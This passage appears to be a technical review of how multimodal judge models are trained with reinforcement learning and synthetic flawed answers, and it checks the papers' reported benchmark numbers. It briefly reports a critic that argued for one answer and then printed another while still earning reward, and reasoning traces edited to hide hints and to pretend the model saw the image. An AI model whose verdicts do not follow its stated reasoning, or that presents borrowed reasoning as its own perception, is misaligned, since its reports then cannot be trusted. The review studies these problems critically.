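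*DAPO* (2025) addresses this problem by discarding unanimous groups and sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. This raised a text model's score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50 points. It also improved the results in *MR-IQA-2* but required 1.87 times as many outputs and about 40% more training time, so the researchers went back to plain GRPO.

Unanimous groups can also protect a critic from bad labels. If a label is wrong but the critic gives the right verdict in all eight outputs, all eight are marked wrong and the critic learns nothing from that label.

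### LLaVA-Critic-R1's data and reward

In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to the roughly 40,000 pairwise samples in LLaVA-Critic's dataset. They kept the image, question, two answers and label, but removed GPT's written reasons and the five criteria that structured them, so that the critic would work out its own way of comparing answers instead of reproducing GPT's.

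The critic no longer learns to imitate GPT's written arguments, but it still learns which answers GPT-4V rates higher, because the labels for about 62% of these pairs come from GPT-4V's ratings.

The critic has to put its reasoning between two tags and its verdict in a box. The verdict can be answer 1, answer 2 or a tie. The reward is

r = 0.9 × preference + 0.1 × format,

where each term is 1 if the output meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't.

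Format can affect training more than its small weight suggests, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. If all eight outputs have the right format, a correct verdict earns 1.0 and a wrong one 0.1, and the advantages in the worked example stay at 0.58 and −1.73. If all eight verdicts are correct but one output lacks the reasoning tags, that output earns 0.9 and the others earn 1.0. Its advantage is then −2.65, the same as that of a single wrong verdict in an otherwise correct group. On easy pairs, training can therefore push the critic as strongly toward using the tags as it pushes toward correct verdicts on harder pairs.

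### How much the judging improved

Wang, Li and colleagues started from Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and did no supervised fine-tuning first. The table also includes results from two of their control experiments, in percent. The second test, which they call MM-RLHF, is the 170-pair MM-RLHF-RewardBench described earlier.

| Version of Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF |
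|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answers directly | 50.7 | 71.8 |
| Untrained, prompted to reason first | 52.1 | 71.8 |
| GRPO with a reward for format only | 55.6 | 69.6 |
| SFT on the same pairs, with GPT's reasons | 51.9 | 72.1 |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 61.5 | 74.7 |

Critic training raised scores by 10.8 points on VL-RewardBench and 2.9 on MM-RLHF compared with the direct answers. The second row is a fairer baseline because LLaVA-Critic-R1 also reasons before its verdict. Compared with that baseline, the gain on VL-RewardBench is 9.4 points.

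The format-only model is an even stricter control. Wang, Li and colleagues trained it on the same pairs but set the preference weight to zero, so training did not reward it for correct verdicts. It still gained 3.5 points on VL-RewardBench over the prompted model, perhaps because more of its outputs contained a readable verdict. That leaves 5.9 points attributable to the preference labels, a little over half of the headline gain. This difference is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the training data shares sources with the benchmark.

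The MM-RLHF result is much weaker evidence. On 170 pairs, a gain of 2.9 points is a difference of five pairs, and the standard error of a single score is about 3.4 points.

The results from other base models make the improvement more convincing. ThinkLite-VL-7B is a version of Qwen-2.5-VL-7B already trained with reinforcement learning on 70,000 problems. MiMo-VL is a separate model family, and its two versions had received different amounts of training.

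| Base model | VL-RewardBench (%) | MM-RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL-7B | 47.3 → 59.8 | 67.0 → 70.0 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-SFT | 61.8 → 67.4 | 70.5 → 77.6 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 61.3 → 66.4 | 68.2 → 78.8 |

Every score rose, and the largest gain on MM-RLHF was 18 pairs. The MiMo models gained only about half as much on VL-RewardBench as the Qwen models, possibly because the benchmark's filter puts Qwen models at a disadvantage that almost any training reduces. The MiMo models started well above 50%, so their gains of 5 to 6 points may better reflect what the training adds.

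Wang, Li and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-11B and write that judging improved across the additional base models. But they report only problem-solving results for Llama, so the evidence on judging comes from the Qwen and MiMo families.

### Supervised fine-tuning on the same data

Supervised fine-tuning on the same 40,000 pairs, with GPT's reasons included, reached 51.9% on VL-RewardBench, almost ten points below reinforcement learning. Three versions trained on the full LLaVA-Critic dataset of 113,000 samples scored about the same, between 51.6% and 52.5%.

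This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. In the tests, every model had to reason between tags and box its answer. LLaVA-Critic-R1 was trained to use this layout, whereas the fine-tuned critics were trained to follow GPT's criteria. The format-only model beat all the fine-tuned critics on VL-RewardBench without learning anything about preferences, which suggests that the layout matters. GRPO also uses more computation on the same amount of data, since it generates several outputs for every pair.

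The researchers then ran GRPO on the fine-tuned critics. The best result rose from 52.5% to 57.9% on VL-RewardBench and from 72.5% to 77.0% on MM-RLHF. They conclude that fine-tuning first has some advantage if the aim is a good judge. The 77.0% is higher than LLaVA-Critic-R1's 74.7%, but by only four pairs, and the same critic is 3.6 points behind on VL-RewardBench, or about 45 pairs. These results favour skipping the supervised stage, at least with this data.

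### Models trained only to solve problems

Wang, Li and colleagues tested whether a model that gets better at answering questions about images also gets better at judging answers. They used four versions of Qwen-2.5-VL-7B trained with reinforcement learning on problems with known solutions.

| Model | VL-RewardBench (%) | MM-RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, prompted to reason | 52.1 | 71.8 |
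| MM-Eureka-7B | 53.8 | 65.9 |
| ThinkLite-VL-7B | 47.3 | 67.0 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 46.1 | 61.8 |
| Vision-R1-7B | 29.3 | 35.3 |

All four judge worse than the base model on MM-RLHF, and three also judge worse on VL-RewardBench. The fourth, MM-Eureka, is better there by less than two points.

Wang, Li and colleagues infer that training on problems damages the ability to judge. Even Vision-R1's better score, 35.3%, is far below chance, which suggests a more specific cause. The model may be failing to give a usable verdict, for example by answering the question about the image instead of comparing the two answers. The problem-trained models also scored 0 on OSWorld, a test in which a model operates a computer, while their base model scored 2.7. Training on one type of task may have made them worse at following other instructions, including instructions to judge. Counting the unreadable verdicts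 would show how much of the loss they explain.

The order of training also matters. The researchers tried several combinations of two datasets, 40,000 preference pairs and ThinkLite's 70,000 problems.

| Training of Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | Average on the two judging tests | Average on 22 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs only | 68.1 | 56.4 |
| Problems only | 57.2 | 56.7 |
| Both mixed together | 64.9 | 55.5 |
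| Preference pairs, then problems | 62.9 | 56.5 |
| Problems, then preference pairs | 64.9 | 57.5 |

When training on problems followed critic training, the model lost 5.2 points in judging and gained almost nothing in problem solving. Critic training therefore works better as the last stage for a developer who wants one model for both tasks, though critic training alone still gives the best judge.

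### Better problem solving and the headline percentages

The first two rows of the table show that, surprisingly, training on preference pairs alone improved problem solving almost as much as training on problems. The reported average rose 3.1 points, from 54.28 to 57.38. The headline average gain of 5.7% is the relative increase.

That average covers 24 benchmarks, including the two judging tests. Without those two, the gain is still about three points, from an average of 53.4 for the base model to 56.4 for LLaVA-Critic-R1. The gain is 2.7 points over the untrained model with the reasoning prompt and 2.4 points over the format-only model.

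Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to more disciplined reasoning and partly to better perception, because comparing two answers forces the model to check them against the image. Their controls fit this account. Prompting the base model to reason raised its average on image reasoning from 42.1 to 43.2, and format training raised it to 43.9. On perception and general questions, the same two changes lowered the average from 58.6 to 57.4. Only critic training raised both averages, to 45.8 and 60.7. However, the controls don't isolate perception, because judging two answers to an exam question also gives a model practice in solving it.

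The other headline figure is a 13.8% gain from self-critique, in which LLaVA-Critic-R1 writes 128 answers to each question, compares them in pairs and advances the winners until one is left. This takes 127 comparisons per question in addition to generating the answers.

The 13.8% is also a relative gain, the average of 16.5% for the critic trained from Qwen and 11.1% for the one trained from ThinkLite. Averaged over five benchmarks, the Qwen-based critic's score rose from 54.9 to 64.0 points, and the ThinkLite-based critic's from 57.2 to 63.5.

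Critic training accounts for about half of the first increase. When the untrained Qwen model chose among the same 128 answers, the average was 59.4, and taking the most common answer gave 58.3. The trained critic averaged 64.0, which is 4.6 points above the untrained model.

A perfect judge would have reached 93.9, so the trained critic recovered only 23% of the possible improvement and the untrained one 11%. The 93.9 figure is somewhat artificial, because with 128 attempts at a multiple-choice question, at least one will usually be right by luck.

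### Why R1-Reward's training became unstable

In *R1-Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) used the same base model and also rewarded verdicts that matched the label, but they had much more trouble with training. They began with Reinforce++, a relative of PPO that standardises advantages over a whole batch instead of within a group. Around step 150, the loss stopped being a valid number and the model began producing garbled text of the maximum length.

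They identify two numerical causes. The first lies in the way PPO and its relatives limit updates. For each token, the loss is

loss = −min( ρ A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ),

where ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the output, A is the advantage, and ε is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. With a positive advantage, the clipping works and a large ρ has no further effect. With a negative advantage, the minimum selects the unclipped term. In one of their examples, a token's log probability has risen from −10 to −0.1, so ρ is e^9.9, or about 19,930. If the advantage is −1, this one token has a loss of 19,930, while a typical token's loss is around 1.

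Such ratios become more likely when a developer updates the model several times on the same outputs or removes the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Zhang, Lu and colleagues set that penalty to zero.

The second cause is the standardisation. Verdicts are easier to get right than long solutions, so late in training most rewards in a batch may be 1. If 255 outputs earn 1 and one earns 0, the advantage is about −16 for the output that earns 0 and 0.06 for each of the others. That one output, which may have a bad label, then dominates the update.

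GRPO is less prone to this problem because, with rewards of 0 and 1, an advantage in a group of G outputs can't exceed √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for eight outputs. Wang, Li and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-VL-7B for about 400 steps with ordinary GRPO and no supervised stage, and they report no collapse. The instability in *R1-Reward* therefore probably comes more from Reinforce++ and its settings than from preference labels in general.

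### The changes in StableReinforce

Zhang, Lu and colleagues call their modified algorithm StableReinforce. Its first change, Pre-CLIP, limits ρ to between 0.001 and 1,000 before the program computes the exponential. In the example above, the ratio falls from 19,930 to 1,000. A value held at the limit no longer depends on the model's parameters, so the token has no effect on the update. Pre-CLIP also prevents numerical overflow, but it doesn't change large ratios within the limit, such as 900.

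The second change, the advantage filter, sets any advantage below −3 or above 3 to zero. This removes the output with an advantage of −16 and keeps the other 255.

The filter has a side effect that *R1-Reward* doesn't discuss. If rewards take only two values and a share p of the outputs earn the higher one, a wrong output has an advantage of −√( p / (1 − p) ), which reaches −3 at p = 0.9. Once more than 90% of a batch is correct, the filter discards all the wrong outputs in it, so the critic can't learn from them. Training on difficult pairs, as Zhang, Lu and colleagues did, makes such batches less common.

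The third change concerns the reward. The researchers noticed that the model sometimes argued that answer 2 was better and then printed "1". If the label was also 1, the output earned full reward, which taught the model that its verdict need not follow from its reasons. To discourage this, they had an untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B read each output and decide whether reasoning and verdict agreed. The reward became

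reward = result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format.

| Output, in the correct format | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct verdict that follows from the reasoning | 2.0 |
| Correct verdict that contradicts the reasoning | 1.5 |
| Wrong verdict, consistent or not | 0.5 |

Consistency counts only when the verdict is correct. With a separate bonus, the model could have earned a good reward by being consistently wrong.

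The incentive for consistency is fairly mild, because a correct verdict that contradicts the reasoning still receives three times the reward of a wrong verdict that follows from it. Suppose the model's reasoning favours the right answer with probability q. Following the reasoning gives an average reward of 0.5 + 1.5q and contradicting it gives 1.5 − q, so following is better whenever q is above 0.4. Without the consistency term, the threshold would be 0.5. The check also covers only whether the reasoning and verdict agree, so reasoning that describes an object missing from the image passes as long as the verdict follows from it.

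### Data and curriculum

The training set, R1-Reward-200K, combines about 106,000 human-labelled pairs from MM-RLHF with 100,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, VLFeedback, POVID and WildVision. The correct answer is first in half of the pairs and second in the other half, so a critic can't gain by always preferring one position. Unlike LLaVA-Critic-R1, R1-Reward can't declare a tie.

Training had two stages. Zhang, Lu and colleagues first had GPT-4o judge each pair and write out its reasoning, allowing it up to three attempts to reach the labelled verdict. Supervised fine-tuning on this material took about eight hours on four GPUs and taught the model the task and the format. They then ran reinforcement learning for another twelve hours, using only pairs on which GPT-4o had needed at least two attempts or had failed all three.

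The number of attempts is only a rough measure of difficulty because the researchers set GPT-4o's temperature to 0. At that setting, a model chooses its most probable token each time, so repeated attempts should differ little. The rule therefore mostly selects pairs on which GPT-4o disagreed with the label. Some of these are hard, and some probably have the wrong label. *R1-Reward* describes no human check like the one that removed about three in four of VL-RewardBench's filtered pairs.

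### R1-Reward's results from a single verdict

These results use one verdict per pair. The last column has the best score among the earlier models in the comparison.

| Test | R1-Reward (%) | Best earlier model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, macro average | 71.4 | 70.0 (IXC-2.5-Reward) |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 82.2 | 71.9 (Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench, accuracy | 80.6 | 82.4 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
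| MM-RLHF-RewardBench, Acc+ | 54.4 | 65.2 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |

The abstract reports a 14.3% improvement on Multimodal RewardBench, which is again relative and equals 10.3 percentage points. Zhang, Lu and colleagues consider this their best evidence of generalisation, because the benchmark overlaps little with their training data. The improvement is broad. R1-Reward scored 83.1% on mathematics and 79.6% on coding, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 76.3% and 71.3%. However, Claude led on knowledge and three commercial models were slightly ahead on visual question answering, so the paper is wrong to claim that R1-Reward was best in every category. Its 99.6% on safety is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the benchmark's public release lacks the hateful memes and the remaining bias questions all have the same correct response.

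R1-Reward's lead on VL-RewardBench is small by macro average. It scores 85.7% on hallucination, against 62.5% for IXC-2.5-Reward, but only 63.8% on general questions, against 84.7%. Its hallucination score may come partly from overlap between its training data and the benchmark. Li, Fan and colleagues found that 326 of the benchmark's 1,247 pairs overlap with RLAIF-V, one of R1-Reward's training sources. Models they trained on RLAIF-V got 80% of these pairs right, while models that had never seen the data got 60% to 64%. On the other 921 pairs, the models trained on RLAIF-V had no lead.

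R1-Reward's reported overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench, 71.92%, doesn't match its category scores, which average about 77.2% when weighted by the number of pairs in each category. *Rationale Matters* reports 75.22% overall for its own, later critic, which puts it 3.3 points ahead of R1-Reward. If R1-Reward's category scores are right, R1-Reward is about two points ahead instead. The discrepancy doesn't affect the results on Multimodal RewardBench, where the later critic leads by 85.6% to 82.2%.

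On MM-RLHF-RewardBench, R1-Reward trails MM-RLHF-Reward-7B, the older critic that writes a critique before scoring, by 1.4 points in accuracy and 8.7 in Acc+. Zhang, Lu and colleagues point out that the older critic's training data closely resembles this test. But R1-Reward's training set also includes all of the MM-RLHF data, so the same concern applies to R1-Reward.

### What the ablations isolate

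For its ablations, R1-Reward trained several versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on its 200,000 pairs and tested them on VL-RewardBench. The last column is a macro average of the category scores because of the problem with overall accuracy.

| Training method | General (%) | Hallucination (%) | Reasoning (%) | Macro average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 56.7 | 56.0 | 48.7 | 53.8 |
| Written critique, then a score | 61.0 | 62.3 | 59.3 | 60.9 |
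| Supervised stage only | 59.9 | 72.3 | 60.0 | 64.1 |
| StableReinforce without Pre-CLIP | 62.1 | 77.4 | 61.2 | 66.9 |
| StableReinforce without the advantage filter | 63.4 | 77.5 | 62.4 | 67.8 |
| Full R1-Reward | 63.8 | 85.7 | 64.8 | 71.4 |

Reinforcement learning raised the score 7.4 points above the supervised stage, with most of the gain on hallucination. Wang, Li and colleagues ran GRPO on a fine-tuned critic and found similar gains of 5.4 points on VL-RewardBench and 4.5 on MM-RLHF. Two teams using different algorithms and data thus found that reinforcement learning improves on supervised training. Neither team gave the supervised critic comparable extra training, so part of the gain could come from training longer.

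The two papers report different gains from supervised fine-tuning alone. In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, it raised Qwen-2.5-VL-7B from 50.7% to about 52% on VL-RewardBench, while R1-Reward's supervised stage reached a macro average of 64.1%. *R1-Reward* doesn't report a score for the untrained model, but the score of about 50% in *LLaVA-Critic-R1* suggests a large gain. R1-Reward had five times as many pairs, its supervised stage taught the format that the test required, and its training sources overlap more with the benchmark. The small gain in *LLaVA-Critic-R1* may therefore be due more to its data and format than to supervised fine-tuning itself.

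Removing Pre-CLIP lowered the score by 4.5 points, and removing the advantage filter lowered it by 3.7. Training finished in both cases, so either change alone seems enough to prevent the collapse. Both drops were mainly in hallucination, where removing either change lowered the score by about eight points. The paper reports one run per version, and reinforcement learning can vary considerably between runs, so it is uncertain which change matters more.

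The ablations don't include scores for the consistency check or the curriculum. Zhang, Lu and colleagues write that evaluation became unreliable without the check, but they don't report how often reasoning and verdict disagreed before or after they added it. They also didn't compare difficult pairs with randomly selected ones. The average output became about 15% shorter during reinforcement learning, so each verdict takes less compute.

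*BaseReward* (2025), which presents a competing reward model, describes R1-Reward as highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt and the order of the two answers. Balanced labels remove the reward for always choosing the same position, but they don't rule out this sensitivity, because the training program checks each output separately and doesn't test whether the critic would reach the same verdict with the answers swapped.

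## MR. Judge and self-trained judges: learning from deliberately flawed answers

Reinforcement learning still needs a label for every pair of answers, and most labels for LLaVA-Critic-R1 and R1-Reward came from people or GPT models. A developer can avoid collecting such labels by having a model insert a mistake into an answer that is probably good. The original should be better, so nobody has to compare the two. These pairs are easy to produce, but a critic trained on them may learn to recognise inserted mistakes instead of the ones models actually make.

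### How MR. Judge makes its training questions

In *MR. Judge*, Pi, Bai and colleagues (2025) started with about 100,000 examples from datasets for training VLMs to answer questions, many of them about charts, diagrams and geometry. Each example had an answer that was meant to be good. The researchers, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Apple, had the open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B write four worse versions of each answer.

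The prompt listed four kinds of error: a misread image, missing information, faulty reasoning and false background knowledge. The model had to decide which kind was most likely for the question, then change the answer so that it contained that error but still sounded reasonable. In one example, a diagram shows the wear on three pairs of shoe soles. In the original answer, overpronation wears down the inner side of the sole and supination the outer side. The altered answer swaps the two.

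The original answer only has to be better than the altered versions, but it might not be. If the original says that a chart has five bars when it has six, a model that changes the five to a six improves the answer, and the label is wrong. Pi and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

The judge receives two to four answers in random order and picks the best. Its instructions rank harmlessness first, then accuracy, then detail. With four answers instead of two, a guess is right only a quarter of the time rather than half, so reinforcement learning rewards fewer lucky guesses.

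### Reasoning from a model that cannot see the image

Reinforcement learning alone improved the judge but produced little of the re-checking that the researchers wanted to see in its reasoning. They therefore fine-tuned it first on reasoning from a text-only model, a version of Qwen2.5-32B that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. This took three steps:

1. Qwen2.5-VL-32B describes the image in detail.
2. The text-only model reads the description, the question and the answers, and argues for one answer. The description may omit the deciding detail, so the prompt reveals the correct choice and tells the model to pretend it doesn't know.
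3. Another language model deletes any remaining mention of the hint and changes phrases such as "based on the description" to "the image shows".

The third step makes the reasoning look better founded than it was. The judge learns to describe what the image shows from text written by a model that never saw the image. The instructions for removing hints also replace a remark that the hint points to answer B with "Wait, there seems to be something wrong, let's reconsider." The hint prompted that reconsideration, but the judge won't have a hint when it is used.

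The finished judge still shows some of this. In one of its published verdicts, it objects to a description of a children's soccer match because the goalposts "aren't mentioned in the image". The verdict was correct, but the wording fits a written description rather than an image.

The reinforcement learning stage used GRPO with the same reward weights as LLaVA-Critic-R1. After fine-tuning on long reasoning, the model produced some outputs that were repetitive or never finished. The researchers gave such outputs no reward once they passed a length limit, and both parts of the reward then rose steadily.

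It is unclear how much data this took, because Pi and colleagues describe about 3,000 reasoning traces and 5,000 questions for reinforcement learning in one place, but 31,703 traces and 52,080 questions in another.

### MR. Judge's results on VL-RewardBench

The judges started from Qwen2.5-VL with 3 or 7 billion parameters. All figures are for a single verdict per pair, in percent.

| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall | Macro average |
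|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 65.8 | 62.4 |
| 3B, fine-tuning only | 59.6 | 78.9 | 52.8 | 69.4 | 63.8 |
| 3B, reinforcement learning only | 66.1 | 78.8 | 52.5 | 70.2 | 65.8 |
| 3B, both stages | 65.0 | 81.6 | 54.1 | 72.2 | 66.9 |
| 7B, fine-tuning only | 55.2 | 79.8 | 56.6 | 70.3 | 63.9 |
| 7B, reinforcement learning only | 60.2 | 82.5 | 56.6 | 72.7 | 66.4 |
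| 7B, both stages | 68.7 | 83.2 | 61.4 | 75.5 | 71.1 |

The paper reports a macro average of 68.9 for the fine-tuned 7B judge, but the judge's three category scores average 63.9. With the corrected average, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning adds 7.2 points rather than 2.2.

Either stage alone seems to provide most of the improvement. Pi and colleagues don't report a score for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL, but *LLaVA-Critic-R1* put the 7B model at about 51% on this benchmark. Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning adds 2.8 points overall for the 7B judge and 2.0 for the 3B judge, compared with reinforcement learning alone. These differences are small for a test of 1,250 pairs, although both judges improved.

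The finished 7B judge leads GPT-4o by 9.7 points overall, which the abstract gives as 9.9%. On reasoning, however, it trails GPT-4o by nine points, and the 3B judge scores barely above chance. These weak results are disappointing because faulty reasoning was one of the four errors in the training data. Learning to spot planted errors may not help much with exam questions that the judge can't solve.

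The hallucination result warrants some caution, because two of that category's sources, POVID and RLHF-V, also pair an answer with an edited copy of it. In one benchmark pair shown in the paper, two descriptions of a motorcyclist in a parking lot are nearly identical, but the worse one ends by mentioning a parking sign that isn't in the image. A critic that has learned to compare edited copies should do well on such pairs but may do less well on two answers that different models wrote independently.

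Pi and colleagues also omit the general and hallucination scores of CAREVL and IXC-2.5-Reward because an outdated evaluation script had mixed up parts of the two categories. Comparisons with these critics in earlier sections are therefore less certain for those categories and for macro averages, but the reasoning and overall scores are unaffected.

### Selecting answers on MM-Vet

The researchers also tested MR. Judge on MM-Vet, a set of open-ended questions about images. A model wrote four answers to each question, MR. Judge-7B picked one, and GPT-4V graded it against a reference answer. InternVL-2B's score rose the most, from 52.3 to 60.0, so the reported 7.7% gain is a difference of 7.7 points. The other five results rose by 3.8 to 7.0 points.

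Two of these six results look wrong. The 0.5B and 7B versions of LLaVA-OneVision have almost the same score in every column, before and after selection, which is hard to believe for models that differ so much in size.

The experiment also has no untrained judge for comparison. In the similar test of LLaVA-Critic-R1, an untrained Qwen model choosing among the same answers produced about half of the gain. Some of MR. Judge's gain on MM-Vet may likewise come from simply having a reasonably capable VLM choose among four answers.

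### A judge that learns from its own verdicts

MR. Judge relied on larger models to add flaws to the answers and supply the reasoning. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), from Meta and the University of Washington, used a single model, Llama-3.2-11B, to write the answers, add flaws to some of them, and judge the results. They took about 100,000 prompts from LLaVA-OneVision's training data.

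For open questions, such as requests for a caption, the model writes two answers. It keeps one as the better answer and rewrites the other, changing one or two details but keeping the style and length the same. The method does not check that the changed answer is worse. Some prompts allow the model to "change the perspective" on a feature, which may not introduce an error.

For closed questions, where the answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter, the model generates 16 answers. The most frequent answer counts as correct if it appears at least five times, and a different answer from the same 16 becomes the worse one in the pair. Questions where no answer appears five times are dropped. Pairs for open questions don't go through this consistency check before judging begins.

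The rest of the loop is the same for both. The current judge compares each pair in both orders and writes its reasons. The researchers keep its reasons and verdicts only if it picks the intended answer both times, then fine-tune the judge on them. The next round uses the fine-tuned judge.

In the first round, 19% of the data was kept. A judge guessing at random in each order would pass 25% of pairs, so the untrained model was probably choosing by position much of the time. By the fourth round, the share had risen to 43% because the judge agreed more often with the manufactured labels, which is useful only as far as those labels are right.

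The whole process took about 400 GPU-hours. Lin and colleagues estimate that labeling the same amount of data would cost $500,000 to $1 million with human annotators and $5,000 to $10,000 with GPT-4.

### Majority answers instead of correct ones

For comparison, the researchers built pairs for closed questions from the datasets' known correct answers. Surprisingly, pairs built from majority answers worked better, by an average of 8.6% on VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs and 9.5% on Multimodal RewardBench's visual questions.

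One reason is that more of the majority pairs passed the filter, because the judge is the same model that produced the majority answers and tends to agree with them. When the researchers cut the majority data to the size of the correct-answer data, the advantage shrank but didn't disappear.

They suspect that correct verdicts often came with bad reasons. In one case, two answers transcribe a long number from an image, and the worse one has an extra zero. The judge missed the extra zero and picked the right answer because that answer said more about the font and layout. The filter keeps this example because it checks only the verdict. But majority voting doesn't check the reasons either, so this explains only part of the remaining gap.

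Majority labels also tend to reinforce errors that the model makes most of the time, which a short benchmark comparison may not reveal. If the model answers a question 16 times, giving the wrong answer B nine times and the correct answer C seven times, the loop labels B as better. The judge will probably agree, and the next round trains it on its argument for B. The loop can still make the judge more consistent in what it mostly gets right.

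### Where the self-trained judge stalls

These are the results on VL-RewardBench by round, in percent.

| Round | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 29.7 | 30.4 | 54.9 | 38.3 |
| 1 | 39.8 | 36.2 | 59.6 | 45.2 |
| 2 | 45.3 | 52.9 | 58.0 | 52.1 |
| 3 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 61.2 | 48.8 |
| 4 | 50.3 | 51.4 | 59.6 | 53.8 |

The gain of 15.5 points is large, but progress was uneven. Hallucination accuracy fell by ten points, or about 77 pairs, in round 3, far more than chance would explain. Lin and colleagues describe the gains on general questions and hallucination as monotonic, which their table contradicts. They also used the two benchmarks to decide when to stop, so the final scores are slightly inflated.

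The choice of baseline affects the measured gain even more. The original VL-RewardBench results, which Pi and colleagues reprint, give the same untrained Llama a macro average of 43.7%, with 60.8% on reasoning. Compared with those figures, the self-trained judge improved by about ten points overall and did not improve on reasoning. The baseline scores may differ because of the prompt, which demanded a strict output format. If the untrained model often failed to follow that format, some of the improvement came from better formatting.

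CAREVL, which uses the same base model but learned from GPT-4o's judgments, has an overall accuracy of 70.7%, while the self-trained judge's category scores work out to about 53%. Training without a stronger teacher evidently lowers accuracy considerably on this benchmark.

The gains on Multimodal RewardBench were much smaller.

| Round | General | Knowledge | Reasoning | Safety | Visual questions | Average |
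|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 59.0 | 50.6 | 51.7 | 31.7 | 56.5 | 49.9 |
| 1 | 62.5 | 53.2 | 50.0 | 28.9 | 65.1 | 51.9 |
| 2 | 59.1 | 50.6 | 51.3 | 30.4 | 69.3 | 52.1 |
| 3 | 59.9 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 30.7 | 70.1 | 53.8 |
| 4 | 59.1 | 55.6 | 53.1 | 32.9 | 68.9 | 53.9 |

Visual questions account for more than half of the four-point gain. Their short answers resemble those to the closed questions in the training data. Safety scores stayed well below chance, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the lack of biased or harmful answers in the training pairs.

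The flat result for general questions combines two opposite changes. Accuracy at recognising correct answers rose from 54% to 64% on prompts from VisitBench, a set of everyday instructions, but fell from 58% to 52% on captions from NoCaps. The researchers attribute the fall to the wider variety of objects in NoCaps images. It is still a problem for the method, which used inserted errors specifically for captions.

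### Wrong answers from tree search

Developers can get cheap labels without planting errors by having a model attempt a question with a known answer many times, since some attempts will fail. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, collected such attempts with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many sequences of choices without trying them all.

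Here each node of the tree is a step in a solution. The program continues the solution from a promising node, estimates how likely that path is to end in the right answer, and uses the estimate to decide where to continue next. If three of four continuations from a step reach the right answer, a simple estimate of that step's value is 0.75. Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote the steps, and a second VLM, Seed1.6-VL, helped select among them.

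The search produces short and long solutions, some right and some wrong, and the wrong ones contain mistakes that a VLM really made. The researchers paired right solutions with wrong ones in all four combinations of length, so length is a poor clue to the label.

They added 13,000 of these pairs to about 142,000 pairs from existing datasets. They also built M-JudgeBench, a benchmark of 3,712 pairs in ten subtasks. It tests whether a judge can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, both when the same model wrote them and when different models did, whether length misleads the judge, and whether it notices flawed reasoning behind a correct final answer.

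| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | VL-RewardBench (%) | Multimodal RewardBench, no safety (%) | M-JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 63.9 | 65.7 | 50.8 |
| Fine-tuned on existing pairs | 77.2 | 65.4 | 53.5 |
| Fine-tuned with tree-search pairs added | 76.8 | 65.7 | 57.5 |
| Fine-tuned on existing pairs, then reinforcement learning on both kinds | 80.8 | 65.5 | 62.4 |

In fine-tuning, the tree-search pairs help only on the researchers' own benchmark. About 70% of that gain comes from one subtask, in which the correct answer is a bare "Final Answer: X" and the wrong one has a full explanation. A judge that always chose the shorter answer would score 100% there. All the answering models got these questions wrong, so the judge probably can't solve them either.

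Reinforcement learning brought larger gains, but the researchers didn't run it without the tree-search pairs, so the contribution of those pairs is unknown. The paper wrongly claims that the final judge is the best on all three benchmarks. In its own comparison, R1-Reward scores 80.1% on Multimodal RewardBench, almost 15 points higher than the final judge.

The fine-tuning results add to the doubts about VL-RewardBench. When Chen, Yao and colleagues trained LLaVA-v1.6 on the existing pairs alone, its VL-RewardBench score rose from 39.9% to 72.6%, while its M-JudgeBench score fell from 45.7% to 44.1%. They had removed questions that overlapped with VL-RewardBench, so the benchmark's filter, which used a model from the same LLaVA-1.6 family, is a more likely explanation than memorised test items.

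### Whether inserted errors resemble real ones

M-JudgeBench contains both inserted and real mistakes. For the process subtasks, a model inserted a small visual error, a logical flaw or a slip such as a misspelling or a wrong digit into a correct solution. For the comparison subtasks, the wrong solutions are real failures. GPT-4o recognised 90.3% of the inserted visual errors, but it chose the correct solution in only 54.9% of the comparison pairs made up of two short solutions from the same model. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 99.2% and 73.6%.

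These two tasks differ in question difficulty as well as in the origin of the errors. The researchers inserted errors into solutions to easy questions, which several models had answered correctly, while the real failures come from hard questions that a strong model got wrong. The gap therefore overstates the effect of using inserted errors.

The change with training is more informative because it compares each subtask with itself. The table shows the reported results, in percent, averaged over the six models that Chen, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned.

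| Subtask | Before | Existing pairs | Tree-search pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure, short solutions by the same model | 53.5 | 57.7 | 62.0 |
| Real failure, long solutions by the same model | 55.4 | 59.9 | 60.3 |
| Inserted visual error | 80.2 | 84.8 | 86.7 |
| Inserted logical flaw | 84.7 | 91.2 | 94.8 |
| Inserted slip | 64.7 | 83.7 | 78.8 |

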